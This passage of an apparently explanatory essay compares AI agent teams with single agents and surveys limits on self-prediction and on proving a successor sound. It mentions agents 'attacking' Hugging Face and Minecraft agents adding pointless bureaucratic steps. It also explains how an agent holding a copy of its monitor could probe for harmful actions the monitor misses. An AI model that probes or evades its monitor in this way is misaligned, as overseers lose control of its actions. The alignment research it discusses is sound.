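Teams seem to help much less on ordinary reasoning questions. Researchers at Stanford University gave single agents and five kinds of team the same amount of compute to answer questions that take several steps. According to The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*, the single agent nearly always did best or as well as the best team. The researchers' explanation is that agents lose information whenever they hand work to one another, while a single agent keeps everything in one line of reasoning. Teams did better when the researchers deliberately corrupted much of the text, and teamwork helped weaker models more than strong ones.

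Yubin Kim and colleagues also gave teams and single agents equal budgets in a 2025 study of several kinds of task. On financial analysis, which divides into separate questions, the best arrangement of agents beat a single agent by about 81%. On planning tasks where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Amdahl's law limits how much extra workers can help with such tasks, but it doesn't predict that they will make the results worse, as they did here.

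*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Aneesh Pappu and colleagues, 2026) reported that teams of language models failed to match their best member, even when told which member that was. In the worst case, a team performed more than a third worse than its expert. The agents could usually identify the expert, but they compromised between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams compromised more. Compromising also reduced the damage done by a member who was trying to mislead the others.

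Like human groups, teams of agents do worse when a member who is right can't easily prove it. The agents in Pappu and colleagues' study had no scores to show whose answer was better. Park and colleagues think this is why their own study reached such different conclusions. When they tested agents on Terminal-Bench, whose computing tasks often give little reliable sign of partial progress, a team of two did no better than two agents working separately.

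Groups can do badly when nothing settles their disagreements. In a game by researchers at NTT and Harvard, each agent sees a small part of a national flag and the group has to agree on the country. Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, a Croatian news report on the study, puts the ideal group size at 16 agents. Smaller groups saw too little of the flag, while larger ones split into camps whose members kept confirming one another's guesses.

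Teams of agents can do even worse when the goal is open-ended. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes a test in which 50 copies of GPT-6.1 Sol had three hours to build a civilisation in the video game Minecraft. Zombies killed many of them on the first night, and the survivors grew cautious and bureaucratic. Four agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" to use one piece of bone meal on one block of wheat. This was only one trial, but the agents had no score from which they could tell that they were wasting time.

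### What successful teams have in common

Most of the successful teams had a verifier. In the packing task, an agent that saw a colleague's score rise knew the new method was worth copying, and an agent with a bad idea could not persuade the others to use it. But a verifier is not enough if no agent makes progress. On the Kimi-Linear task in the table above, nearly every attempt scored zero, so the agents had little to share and separate attempts did slightly better than teams.

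Teams also benefit when the work can be divided. The formal proof, on which teams gained most, had many gaps that agents could fill separately, and each filled gap added to the score. In another test, Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 pieces of open-source software. According to Park and colleagues' summary, these agents found more flaws than agents working separately, but they also used more tokens and searched more widely. In the areas that both groups searched, they needed about the same number of tokens to find each flaw, so there is no clear sign that the team searched any better.

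The programming company Cursor has taken division of labour further. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* describes a system in which planners break a job into smaller and smaller tasks and workers write the code. An earlier version made about 1,000 changes an hour and relied on one agent to combine them, which caused more delays than it prevented. The new version can make 1,000 changes a second. At that speed, planners sometimes unknowingly built the same thing twice in different places or blocked each other with competing edits. Cursor had them record their decisions in shared documents, and a neutral agent settled conflicts. It also let agents change code outside their own area, even if this temporarily broke something. This can prevent a deadlock when two modules have to change together and neither agent will go first.

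Cursor tested the system by asking it to rewrite SQLite, a widely used database program, in another programming language. The agents had an 835-page manual but no access to the original code or the internet. Every version of the new system, including one in which a strong model planned and a cheaper one did the work, passed every test in a hidden set with millions of queries. The old system got stuck because its agents made conflicting changes. Planners therefore seem to help on a job with thousands of separate parts, even though a manager hurt the small teams in Wang and colleagues' study, where everyone was trying to improve one score. However, the job was easier than inventing a new database because the manual already described what SQLite should do.

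Cursor says the main advantage of separating planners from workers is that no agent has to keep track of the whole job. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and it tends to overlook things in the middle of a long text well before it reaches that limit. A lone agent on a long job has to remember both the overall goal and the current details, and it often strays from the goal. The Stanford result with corrupted text fits this explanation, since dividing the text helped the agents pick out what mattered. This advantage should shrink as models get better at handling long texts.

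Training also matters, though it is hard to say how much. Brown told interviewers that earlier reasoning models had learned to work alone, and that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, giving them messaging tools and shared goals. While attacking the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents formed teams without being told to. Teams of three to ten can clearly benefit from a shared log or forum without such training. Training together may matter more for teams of thousands, and could explain why OpenAI's 10,000 agents worked together usefully while Wang and colleagues' teams got worse as they grew from 64 to 100 agents. But OpenAI's model was also far more capable, so this is a guess.

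### A faster answer or a better one

A large team of agents may reach an answer sooner than a small one without reaching a better answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, compared teams of different sizes. According to Understanding AI, the biggest improvement came from going from one agent to ten. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. For an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that a team scored slightly higher than the best single agent (86.6% versus 83.7%) on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online.

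Using more agents to finish sooner takes more computing in total. Toby Ord of Oxford University estimates from results for GPT-5.6 Sol that doubling the number of agents makes the work only about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. The writer Ramez Naam argues more generally in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents are better at adding speed than intelligence.

A lone agent doesn't always keep improving with more time, though Brown's remark about credit may mean that one copy of OpenAI's model would eventually have found the Navier–Stokes proof. On the network task, Wang and colleagues found that the average agent scored 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. When two agents each worked for six hours, the pair scored about 57.5 whether or not they communicated, so the gain came mostly from a second attempt. On the first graphics-chip task in the table, though, the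 average team of ten beat the best of 100 separate agents. A lone agent seemed unlikely to match the teams' results there, even with more time or more attempts.

Whether a team is better than a single agent or only faster also depends on the deadline. If one agent would take 82 years to solve a problem that a team solves in four days, then in practice only the team can solve it. In such a case, enough copies can always make up for the lack of time. But if a lone agent would never solve the problem, copies help only if they can combine their findings into a solution that no single copy would have reached.

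### Teams against better models

Most of these studies compare a team with copies of the same model. Wang and colleagues also compared teams of their small Qwen model with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much more capable model, at equal cost. A team of ten Qwen agents costs about $180 to run for 12 hours, roughly the price of one or two Sol agents. With a budget equal to the price of five Sol agents, the Qwen teams won four of eight tasks and lost the other four.

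On the formal proof, one Sol agent beat one Qwen team. But five Sol agents cost as much as eight Qwen teams, and the best of the eight teams scored 52.0 on average, compared with 47.9 for the best of the five Sol agents. Sol's scores vary little between runs, so extra attempts add little, whereas the best Qwen score keeps rising as more teams are run. On a geophysics task, the Qwen teams won by 29.0 to 19.7. Teamwork was hardly necessary to beat Sol there, because the best of ten Qwen agents working alone averaged 21.0. On the first graphics-chip task, one Sol agent scored 20.2, well above the 16.5 that Qwen reached with ten teams.

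Comparing teams at equal cost is sensible for a customer, but it doesn't test whether numbers can replace quality, because the result depends on prices and Sol costs far more per token. Those eight teams also contained 80 agents, so any win for the smaller model took 16 agents for each one of Sol's.

A better model can also make the team unnecessary. Qwen teams nearly tripled the best score of separate agents on the formal proof. When Wang and colleagues repeated the test with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a stronger model, separate agents scored about one point higher than teams. Teams still helped DeepSeek on tasks that were hard for it, such as the pollution problem.

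On the packing task, Park and colleagues' best Sonnet team beat every lone agent running Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's stronger model at the time. But when both models had 72 hours, the best lone Opus agent scored 0.893 and the best lone Sonnet agent 0.891. Since Opus was hardly better than Sonnet at this task, the team's win is little evidence that a team can make up for a large difference in model quality.

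The difference is much larger on ARC-AGI-3. Teams of five Sonnet agents finished only four of the 25 games, even with 20 tries at each. Running many such teams and keeping the best result would therefore finish about 16% of the games, unless a team has some small chance of finishing one of the other 21. Larger teams might do better, but Park and colleagues did not try them. They mention that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now succeed easily on these games.

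## What a system can record, predict and know about itself

A team that cannot match a much better mind may still be able to design one, if its members understand minds well enough. Economists, physicists and logicians have offered proofs that no mind can understand itself completely. Most of these proofs are sound, but each limits only one kind of self-knowledge, which a designer may not need.

### Hayek's argument from complexity

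The economist Friedrich Hayek, in *The Sensory Order* (1952), treated both perceiving and explaining as kinds of classification. In his account, we see a thing by sorting it into classes, such as red, round and edible, and we explain an event by building a model of it from things we have already classified. Hayek argued that any classifier must be more complex than the things it classifies. If so, a brain can explain only things simpler than itself, and can never fully explain a brain.

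Hayek's proof compares two counts. He measures an object's complexity by the number of its properties that matter to the apparatus sorting it, and the apparatus's complexity by the number of different responses it needs. If the apparatus sorts objects by ten yes-or-no properties, an object's complexity is ten, but the apparatus needs a different response for each of the 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. With *n* properties the counts are *n* and 2ⁿ, so by this measure the apparatus is always more complex.

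But Hayek measures the two sides differently, counting the properties of one object but everything the apparatus could do. A kitchen scale that weighs up to five kilograms in one-gram steps has about 5,000 possible readings, while anything placed on it has only one weight. By Hayek's count, the scale is thousands of times as complex as whatever it weighs, yet it can weigh an identical scale. An apparatus needs only ten switches to record ten yes-or-no properties.

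Hayek could answer that weighing a scale does not explain it, since a full explanation must cover how the scale would respond to every possible weight. This is true, but the explanation doesn't have to list 5,000 responses, because a single rule, such as "the spring moves one millimetre for every hundred grams", covers them all.

Hayek's other illustration is a calculating machine whose largest possible result is 999,999,999. The machine cannot show how many different sums it can do, because its display holds nine digits and the number has 18. For the result 999,999,999 alone, 500 million pairs of different numbers add up to it, and the total for all pairs is 250,000,000,000,000,000. The limit holds only for a machine that has to keep everything on its own display, since anyone with a pencil can use the machine to work out the total nine digits at a time.

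### Programs that contain their own description

A more familiar objection is that a complete description of a mind would have to include a description of the description, and so on for ever. The following instruction avoids the regress:

> Write out the following words, then write them again in quotation marks: "Write out the following words, then write them again in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys it ends up with a copy of the whole instruction. A computer program can do the same. This one is in the programming language Python:

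```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The program stores a template for its whole text under the name *s*. The template has a gap, marked `%r`, where the stored text belongs. The last command fills the gap with the stored text in quotation marks and prints the result. (Inside a template, Python needs two percent signs to print one.) The output is the program's own 41 characters. The program avoids an infinite regress by using the stored text in two ways, as a template to fill in and as the words to copy into it.

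In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved a general version of this, now called the recursion theorem. For anything a program can do with a text, there is a program that does it with its own text. For example, a small change gives a program that counts its own characters:

```
s = 's = %r; print(len(s %% s))'; print(len(s % s))
```

It prints 51, which is correct. A programmer could replace the counting routine with one that searches for errors or produces an altered copy. The theorem is also useful well outside programming. *The expressiveness of quasiperiodic and minimal shifts of finite type* (2018) uses the idea to construct sets of tiles in which large blocks fit together by the same rules as single tiles.

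In the late 1940s John von Neumann applied the idea to machines that build other machines. He designed a machine that could make an extra copy of itself without destroying itself, which some people had argued was impossible. It has a constructor, which builds whatever a tape describes, and a copier, which duplicates tapes. The tape describes the constructor, the copier and their controls, but not itself. To reproduce, the machine builds a new set of parts from the tape, copies the tape and attaches the copy. Cells also use DNA in two ways, as instructions for making proteins and as a molecule to copy, although nobody knew this when von Neumann began. Wolpert (2024) points out in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* that von Neumann's proof is essentially the same as Kleene's.

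A system can therefore hold a complete description of its own design, but this may not count as understanding. In *Ask LW*, a forum thread, someone reports a friend's argument that a physical system cannot understand itself because it would have to do so with its own resources. A commenter replies that self-printing programs seem to refute this, and asks how "understand" differs from "be capable of fully specifying". One difference is that a person who understands a program can predict what changing a line of it would do, which the 41-character program can't.

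Describing a system's design also differs from recording everything happening inside it at one instant. Suppose a notebook that holds three yes-or-no marks is in a room with a lamp that is either on or off. The notebook can be in eight states, but the notebook and lamp together can be in sixteen, so no way of taking notes can distinguish all sixteen. More generally, Thomas Breuer proved in *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements* (1995) that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer, whether or not the system obeys quantum mechanics and whether or not chance plays a part. A computer can save the contents of its memory to a disk, but the saved file records the memory as it was a moment ago and leaves out the disk.

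### Predicting one's own next move

A system that stores a complete description of its own design may still be unable to predict what it will do. The standard proof, called a diagonal argument, goes as follows.

1. Suppose somebody has written a predictor, which takes the text of any program that prints "yes" or "no" and correctly says which it will print.
2. Write a contrary program that contains a copy of the predictor. By the recursion theorem, it can also obtain its own text.
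3. Have the contrary program run the predictor on that text.
4. If the prediction is "yes", the contrary program prints "no". If the prediction is "no", it prints "yes".

The prediction is wrong either way. If the predictor runs forever without answering, it has failed too. So no predictor works for every program. Alan Turing used a similar argument in 1936 to prove that no program can always tell whether another program will ever stop.

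The prediction fails only because it is fed back into the program being predicted. Free will and chance play no part. Suppose the predictor times out after an hour and answers "yes" by default. An observer can be sure that the contrary program will then print "no". A programmer could store that fact in the predictor, but the predictor still couldn't output "no" without making that answer false.

The physicist and brain researcher Donald MacKay applied similar reasoning to people in *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*. He imagined an observer who knows everything about a person's brain and predicts whether that person will choose porridge or prunes for breakfast. The prediction can be right if brains are deterministic and the observer keeps it secret. But reading the prediction changes the person's brain state, which the prediction was based on. If the observer adjusts the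 prediction to account for this change, reading the adjusted prediction changes the brain state in a different way, and so on without end. MacKay used this to distinguish voluntary actions from involuntary ones such as sneezing, which people can't stop by reading that they are about to happen.

MacKay was right about contrary people, but he went too far in claiming that no prediction of a choice stays valid once the chooser has seen it. Someone who loves porridge will probably still choose it after seeing the prediction. Repeatedly adjusting a forecast for its own effect can also lead to one that comes true. Suppose some voters like to back the underdog, so that a candidate's share of the vote is 75% minus half the share in the published forecast. A forecast of 60% produces a result of 45%, a forecast of 45% produces 52.5%, and a forecast of 52.5% produces 48.75%. The results get closer and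 closer to 50%, and a forecast of 50% comes true. Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that such a forecast exists whenever the result varies with the forecast without sudden jumps. A choice between two breakfasts has no middle value, so a contrary person can always choose the one that wasn't predicted.

MacKay credited the basic point to a 1950 article by the philosopher Karl Popper. According to Takacs, Popper thought that self-prediction faced a physical and a logical obstacle, and inferred that the universe as a whole is not deterministic. The inference seems to fail, because the contrary program can run on an ordinary computer, where each step determines the next.

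A system cannot predict what it will do by simulating itself in full, because the simulation would have to run faster than the system. Suppose a computer could simulate itself in full at double speed. After one hour, the simulation would have reached the end of the second hour. The simulated computer would have its own simulation, which would have reached the end of the fourth hour, and that one would contain another at the end of the eighth, and so on. After one hour, the computer would have to hold an endless series of its future states in memory, which is impossible.

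A slower simulation avoids this problem. After an hour at half speed, the computer has simulated its first 30 minutes. The simulated computer has simulated its first 15 minutes, and each further simulation covers half as much time, so the series soon gets back to the start, before any simulation had begun. In a 2024 paper, Wolpert uses the recursion theorem to prove that a whole universe can contain a simulation of itself, including the computer that runs it, if a computer can calculate the universe's laws and the simulating computer can add memory as needed. The simulation finishes after the moment it describes, so the computer works out a state that it has already passed through. This answers the objection that such a computer would have to be more powerful than itself.

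Some programs have shortcuts. Adding up the whole numbers from 1 to a million one by one takes about a million steps, but a formula gives the answer, 500,000,500,000, in three. But no shortcut works for every program. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that some problems a computer can solve in a given time cannot be solved in much less. The chess player who can foresee a move only by thinking it through may be facing such a problem.

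### Questions that a device must get wrong

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) extended the argument from prediction to observation and memory. It calls anything that does one of these jobs an "inference device", such as a computer, a telescope with an astronomer, or an archive with a reader. Each device has a setup, which includes the question it is asked, and a conclusion, which is its yes-or-no answer. A device can infer a quantity if, for every value the quantity might have, some setup guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is this the value?"

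Wolpert proved that for every device there is at least one yes-or-no question it cannot reliably answer. The simplest is "Will your answer to this question be no?", to which both answers are wrong. The result does not depend on a trick of language, because Wolpert also gave a version that concerns only the physical world. Suppose the device displays its answer at noon. Under the laws of physics, each state the universe could be in at noon with "yes" on the display would lead to some state at one o'clock. The device is asked whether the universe at one o'clock will be in a state outside this collection of later states. The correct answer is "yes" exactly when the display showed "no".

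More time or computing power makes no difference, and neither does programming the correct answer into the device. The proof doesn't depend on the order of events either, so no archive can answer every question about the past. Wolpert concluded that, even in a deterministic universe, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace was in a limited sense wrong to think that someone who knew enough about the present could predict the whole future. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) derives results like these from the paradox of Epimenides, the Cretan who said that all Cretans were liars.

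The limit is narrow, because a second device could read the first one's display and answer the question that the first cannot. Wolpert also proved that for any quantity, some device can infer it. He noted that the limit often has no practical importance, because people usually want answers to particular questions, not to every possible one.

### Knowing which machine one is

Logicians have also asked whether a machine that reasons about its own knowledge can know which machine it is. The debate began with Kurt Gödel, who proved in 1931 that if a machine can list the rules of a consistent mathematical system that covers basic arithmetic, then some true statements about whole numbers have no proof in that system.

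In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or some problems about whole-number equations are "absolutely unsolvable" (quoted in Barcsák, 2025, *The Ethics of Logic*). The reason is that if a machine could produce exactly the theorems that an ideal mathematician could ever prove, the truths that the machine cannot prove would also be unprovable for the mathematician.

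Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, argues that one can prove Gödel's either-or statement once its terms are precise. But Avron (2020) lists several critics and finds that no two of the usual formulations mean the same thing. The statement is about an idealised mathematician who never makes mistakes or runs out of time, so it has little bearing on what actual people or computers can achieve.

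The philosopher John Lucas in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose from 1989, went further than Gödel and argued that the mind is not a machine. Lucas argued that, given any consistent machine that proves theorems of arithmetic, he could use Gödel's method to construct a statement that the machine cannot prove but that he can see is true. This works against any machine that Lucas understands and knows to be consistent.

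The usual reply is that Gödel's method shows only that the statement is true *if* the machine is consistent, and the machine can prove that much too. To conclude that the statement is true, Lucas has to know that the machine is consistent, but a machine that matched all his reasoning would probably be far too complicated for him to tell. Krajewski (1988), in *Did Gödel prove that we are not machines?*, judges that Lucas's argument begs the question and even implies that Lucas is inconsistent.

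In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf suggested a more modest conclusion: people may be machines but unable to know which machines they are. William Reinhardt proved a version of this in the 1980s, and *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (Alexander, 2011) gives a short proof. Alexander treats a machine's knowledge as a list of everything it knows, which the machine prints one statement at a time. The list includes statements such as "I know that 1 + 1 = 2". The machine knows arithmetic and all the logical consequences of what it knows, and it is truthful if nothing on the list is false.

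Suppose a truthful machine knows that it is truthful and that it is program number 12,345. Gödel's method provides a statement S that amounts to "Program 12,345 never prints S".

1. If S were false, program 12,345 would print it. The machine would then know S, and everything the machine knows is true, so S would be true after all. Therefore S is true.
2. The machine can go through step 1 itself, because it knows which program it is and knows that it is truthful. So it knows S, and prints it.
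3. But if the program prints S, then S is false, which contradicts step 1.

A truthful machine therefore cannot know both its exact code and that it is truthful, but it can know either one. Timothy Carlson proved in 2000 that a truthful machine can know that it is truthful and that it is *some* machine, without knowing which. Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, constructed a truthful machine that knows its code exactly but does not know that it is truthful. The construction relies on Kleene's recursion theorem, which uses the same trick as the 41-character program.

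An AI system that can read its own files is closer to Alexander's machine than to Carlson's. It has to give up knowing that it is truthful, which here means knowing that nothing on an endless list of its beliefs is false. That is not much of a loss, since no sensible person claims to know this about their own beliefs. A physicist who expects some of today's beliefs to turn out wrong can still understand a great deal about brains, including their own.

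Machines can also know things about one another that they cannot know about themselves. Alexander reports that one can rank a collection of machines so that each knows the exact code of all of them and knows that every machine below it is truthful, provided the ranking does not go down forever. This would be more useful to a designer checking weaker systems than to one that wants a guarantee about a system stronger than itself.

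### What a designer can do without

Hayek distinguished between explaining a principle and explaining every detail. Someone who knows how clocks work can build one without being able to predict exactly how fast it will run. Hayek thought people could understand the brain in this way. He also accepted that such knowledge might let them build a machine that reproduces the action of a brain and predicts what it will do. He compared this to building a calculating machine, whose makers know how it works but not the answers it will give. So even if his proof were sound, people might still be able to design a mind as good as their own.

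Compressed knowledge can also be more useful than a complete record. A litre of air contains about 25 billion trillion molecules, and nobody could keep track of them all. But a short formula predicts that heating a sealed bottle of air from 20 °C to 50 °C raises the pressure by about 10%. A commenter in *Ask LW* says most people would see more understanding in the gas laws than in a simulation of every molecule. The commenter leaves open whether brains follow any such laws. If they don't, a designer would need a much longer explanation, though not necessarily a complete one.

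Another commenter notes that people rarely understand anything complicated entirely in their heads, and instead study it in pieces and write things down. A programmer speeding up the part of a program that sorts names needs to know what goes into that part and what should come out, and can ignore the rest of the program. This approach depends on the system having parts that can be studied separately. Human engineers usually design software that way, but nothing in evolution or the training of neural networks favors separable parts.

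A designer that studies a copy of itself is in the position of MacKay's silent observer. Breuer's limit does not apply, because the designer is not part of the copy. A copy running on a faster computer will reach its answer before the original does. An original that sees this answer can still do something else, but that hardly matters for design. The designer wants to know whether a change makes the copy better at mathematics, for example, and can learn this by testing the copy, whatever the original does next.

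The diagonal argument becomes a practical problem when a system can access whatever predicts it. Suppose a company uses a monitoring program to block harmful actions by an AI agent. An agent with its own copy of the monitor could test actions privately until it found a harmful one that the monitor would allow. The company can reduce this risk by keeping the monitor away from the agent.

Copies do not remove the limit that Henry Rice proved in 1953, which is that no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has some given property, such as never printing a wrong answer. This applies to other people's programs as much as to one's own, so a designer cannot have a perfect test that sorts all possible successors into good and bad. Software engineers have always worked under this limit, and they either test their programs on examples or keep to designs simple enough to prove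 correct.

Studying a copy also doesn't help a designer prove that a successor that reasons the same way is reliable, because the proof would still be circular. Löb's theorem (1955) sets a precise limit on what such a proof can establish.

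## Whether a designer can prove its successor sound

A careful designer might want proof that a successor will reason correctly before switching it on. Logicians call a set of reasoning rules sound if it proves only true statements, and consistent if it never proves a contradiction.

Let T be a consistent set of axioms and rules that covers basic arithmetic. T ⊢ φ means that T proves the statement φ, □φ is the statement "T proves φ", and ⊥ is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, is

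T ⊬ ¬□⊥.

In words, T cannot prove that it will never prove a contradiction. Martin Löb's theorem is more general:

if T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

The statement □φ → φ means "if T proves φ, then φ is true". By Löb's theorem, T can prove this statement only if T can also prove φ. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which φ is ⊥, a contradiction. Because ⊥ is false, the statement then means that T never proves ⊥, so T can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.

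The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence S that amounts to "If T proves S, then φ". Suppose T proves □φ → φ.

1. If T proves S, it can also prove that it has done so, and the two together give φ. T can follow this argument, so it proves □S → □φ.
2. Combining this with □φ → φ, T proves □S → φ.
3. But □S → φ is just S, so T has proved S, and can therefore prove □S.
4. From □S and □S → φ, T proves φ.

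Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the effect. Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length in 2019, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies it to programs that read each other's code. Two copies of a program play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. Each copy cooperates only if it finds a short enough proof that the other will. One can prove that if such a proof exists, both will cooperate. Löb's theorem then guarantees that the proof exists if the length limit is high enough, so the theorem can sometimes help copies rely on each other.

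### Trust that shrinks with each generation

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what Löb's theorem means for self-modifying agents. A design "tiles" if an agent with that design would choose to build another like itself.

Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant and acts only when it can prove in T that the action is safe. It wants to hand over to a faster successor that uses T and follows the same rule. The handover is also an action, so the agent needs a proof that it is safe. The natural argument is:

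1. The successor will take only actions that T proves safe.
2. Any action that T proves safe is safe.
3. Therefore everything the successor does will be safe.

The agent can establish step 1 by reading the successor's code. Step 2 is □φ → φ for every possible action, where φ is the statement "this action is safe". If T could prove all of these statements, by Löb's theorem it would prove every action safe, including opening all the valves at once. The agent therefore can't use this argument to approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

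A stronger system can prove a weaker one sound. Let T₁ be T with an extra axiom that everything T proves is true, let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent using T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈. After ten handovers, the plant has an agent that uses T and can't approve a successor. Starting higher in the sequence only postpones this, and every successor can prove less than its maker.

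Researchers have tried to patch the argument, but according to *A simple model of the Löbstacle*, a forum post, the strongest patches lead to contradictions and weaker ones can lead to endless procrastination. For example, an agent that must press a button at some point may prove that its successor will press it tomorrow, and so do nothing today. If every successor reasons the same way, none of them ever presses it. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares 2014) describes a more successful case, in which certain agents can approve similar successors if they can first prove some convenient facts about their environment. They probably couldn't prove such facts about a real chemical plant.

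### Choices a designer cannot foresee

The agent could avoid step 2 by checking separately that each action its successor might take is safe. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, reply that if the agent could work out what its successor would do in every situation, the successor would not be any smarter than the agent. They call this the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict machines smarter than themselves.

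Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that as a chess program gets stronger, its programmers become surer that it will win and less sure of its next move. The programmers of Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, could not have listed its moves in advance. But as *Vingean reflection* explains, they knew how it searched through possible games, which gave them good reason to believe that it was trying to win and would be good at it.

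*Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) studies how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that may be far more intelligent. The agent has to use general statements, such as "every action my successor takes will be one that it has proved safe". But to conclude that those actions are safe, it needs the step that Löb's theorem blocks. Soares and Fallenstein compare a military drone with an AI general in charge of a whole war. Existing methods could prove that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but the general would have far more freedom to invent strategies that nobody had considered.

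The Vingean principle is weaker when answers are easier to check than to find. A designer may be able to check a proof it could never have found, and so use a smarter successor's mathematics without trusting the successor. This works less well for a war plan, because its flaws may not show until somebody tries it.

### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program that changes its own code only when it can prove the change would be beneficial. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its code and what it knows about its environment, along with a formula for how much each outcome is worth. While one part works on the program's task, another searches for a proof that some change would be beneficial. When it finds one, the program makes the change, which can affect any part of its code, including the proof search.

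Before making a change, the machine also has to prove that changing now is better than continuing to search. If it finds a way to sort names 10% faster, it must show that adopting this at once is better than waiting for whatever else it might find. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) concludes that every change the machine makes is therefore globally optimal, so it can't get stuck at a local optimum. But these changes are optimal only relative to the machine's axioms and what it can prove from them.

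This requirement is the main reason the Gödel machine has remained largely theoretical. It may be feasible to prove that a change to a small, well-defined program saves time. But few sets of axioms describe a hospital or a stock market well enough to prove that a change will lead to better decisions there. Engineers usually have experimental evidence that a change helps, but the Gödel machine cannot act on that evidence unless its axioms allow it to derive a proof from it.

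Löb's theorem causes further trouble when the machine considers replacing its proof searcher, though not when it considers a faster sorting routine. With a new proof searcher, the machine would later change itself based on the new searcher's proofs. To show that those changes will be good, the current version would have to show that what the new searcher proves is true.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that any system that accepts only provable improvements misses infinitely many real ones. For example, suppose a program's only job is to print 1, but the current version first searches for a contradiction in T and prints 1 only if it finds one. If T is consistent, the search never ends, so replacing the program with one that prints 1 immediately is an improvement. A machine that reasons in T can't prove this, because it would have to prove that T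 is consistent, and Gödel's theorem shows that a consistent T can't prove its own consistency.

### Settling for less than proof

A designer can often prove that a successor is no less reliable than itself. Gödel gave a similar proof for set theory in 1938. He showed that if the usual axioms are consistent, they remain consistent when the axiom of choice is added. The agent at the chemical plant can likewise prove that a faster successor will rely only on proofs that are valid in T, but the successor will inherit any fault in T.

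The logician Sergei Artemov has argued since 2019 that arithmetic can prove its own consistency in a weaker sense than Gödel's. A single procedure can take any proof in arithmetic and produce another arithmetic proof that the first does not end in a contradiction. But the procedure covers only one proof at a time, while the plant's agent has to approve all its successor's future proofs at once.

Another approach is to replace certainty with probability. In 2013 Christiano and colleagues devised a logic that can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Yudkowsky cautions in his post about the result, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, that the logic does not remove the obstacle. Soares and Fallenstein also report that many of Gödel's difficulties carried over to early probabilistic logics.

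*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) later gave a method that a computer could in principle run. It sets probabilities through a market in which each mathematical statement is a share worth a dollar if true and nothing if false. A price of 90 cents means a probability of 90%. The market is a "logical inductor" if no trader using a reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited sum. If the prices kept being wrong in the same way, such a trader could profit from the error without limit, so in a logical inductor the error must disappear in the long run.

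Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor learns to trust arithmetic up to any specified length of proof. For example, on day *n* it might consider whether any proof of at most 10ⁿ symbols derives a contradiction from arithmetic. If arithmetic is consistent, the probability it gives to there being no such proof approaches 100% as the days pass. But the probability it gives to there being no such proof of any length approaches a limit below 100%. The inductor also learns to trust its later beliefs. If it supposes that it will one day give a statement a probability above 90%, then on that supposition it now gives the statement a probability of at least about 90%.

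This is close to how people trust arithmetic, which has worked for thousands of years although few users have seen a proof of its consistency. But Garrabrant and colleagues call their method "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The method doesn't choose actions and uses computation very inefficiently, and most of its guarantees apply only in the long run, with little indication of how long that is.

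*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches proofs for agents that do choose, by picking the action with the best expected result. Under certain assumptions, such an agent never prefers modifying itself to leaving a later decision to its future self, even if it doesn't know what that decision will be. One assumption is that each modification changes only one future choice. Another is that the agent estimates the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows some error in this estimate. The error carries over to the result without growing, but unless it shrinks towards zero as the agent learns, the agent may keep a reason to modify itself.

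### Checking each change

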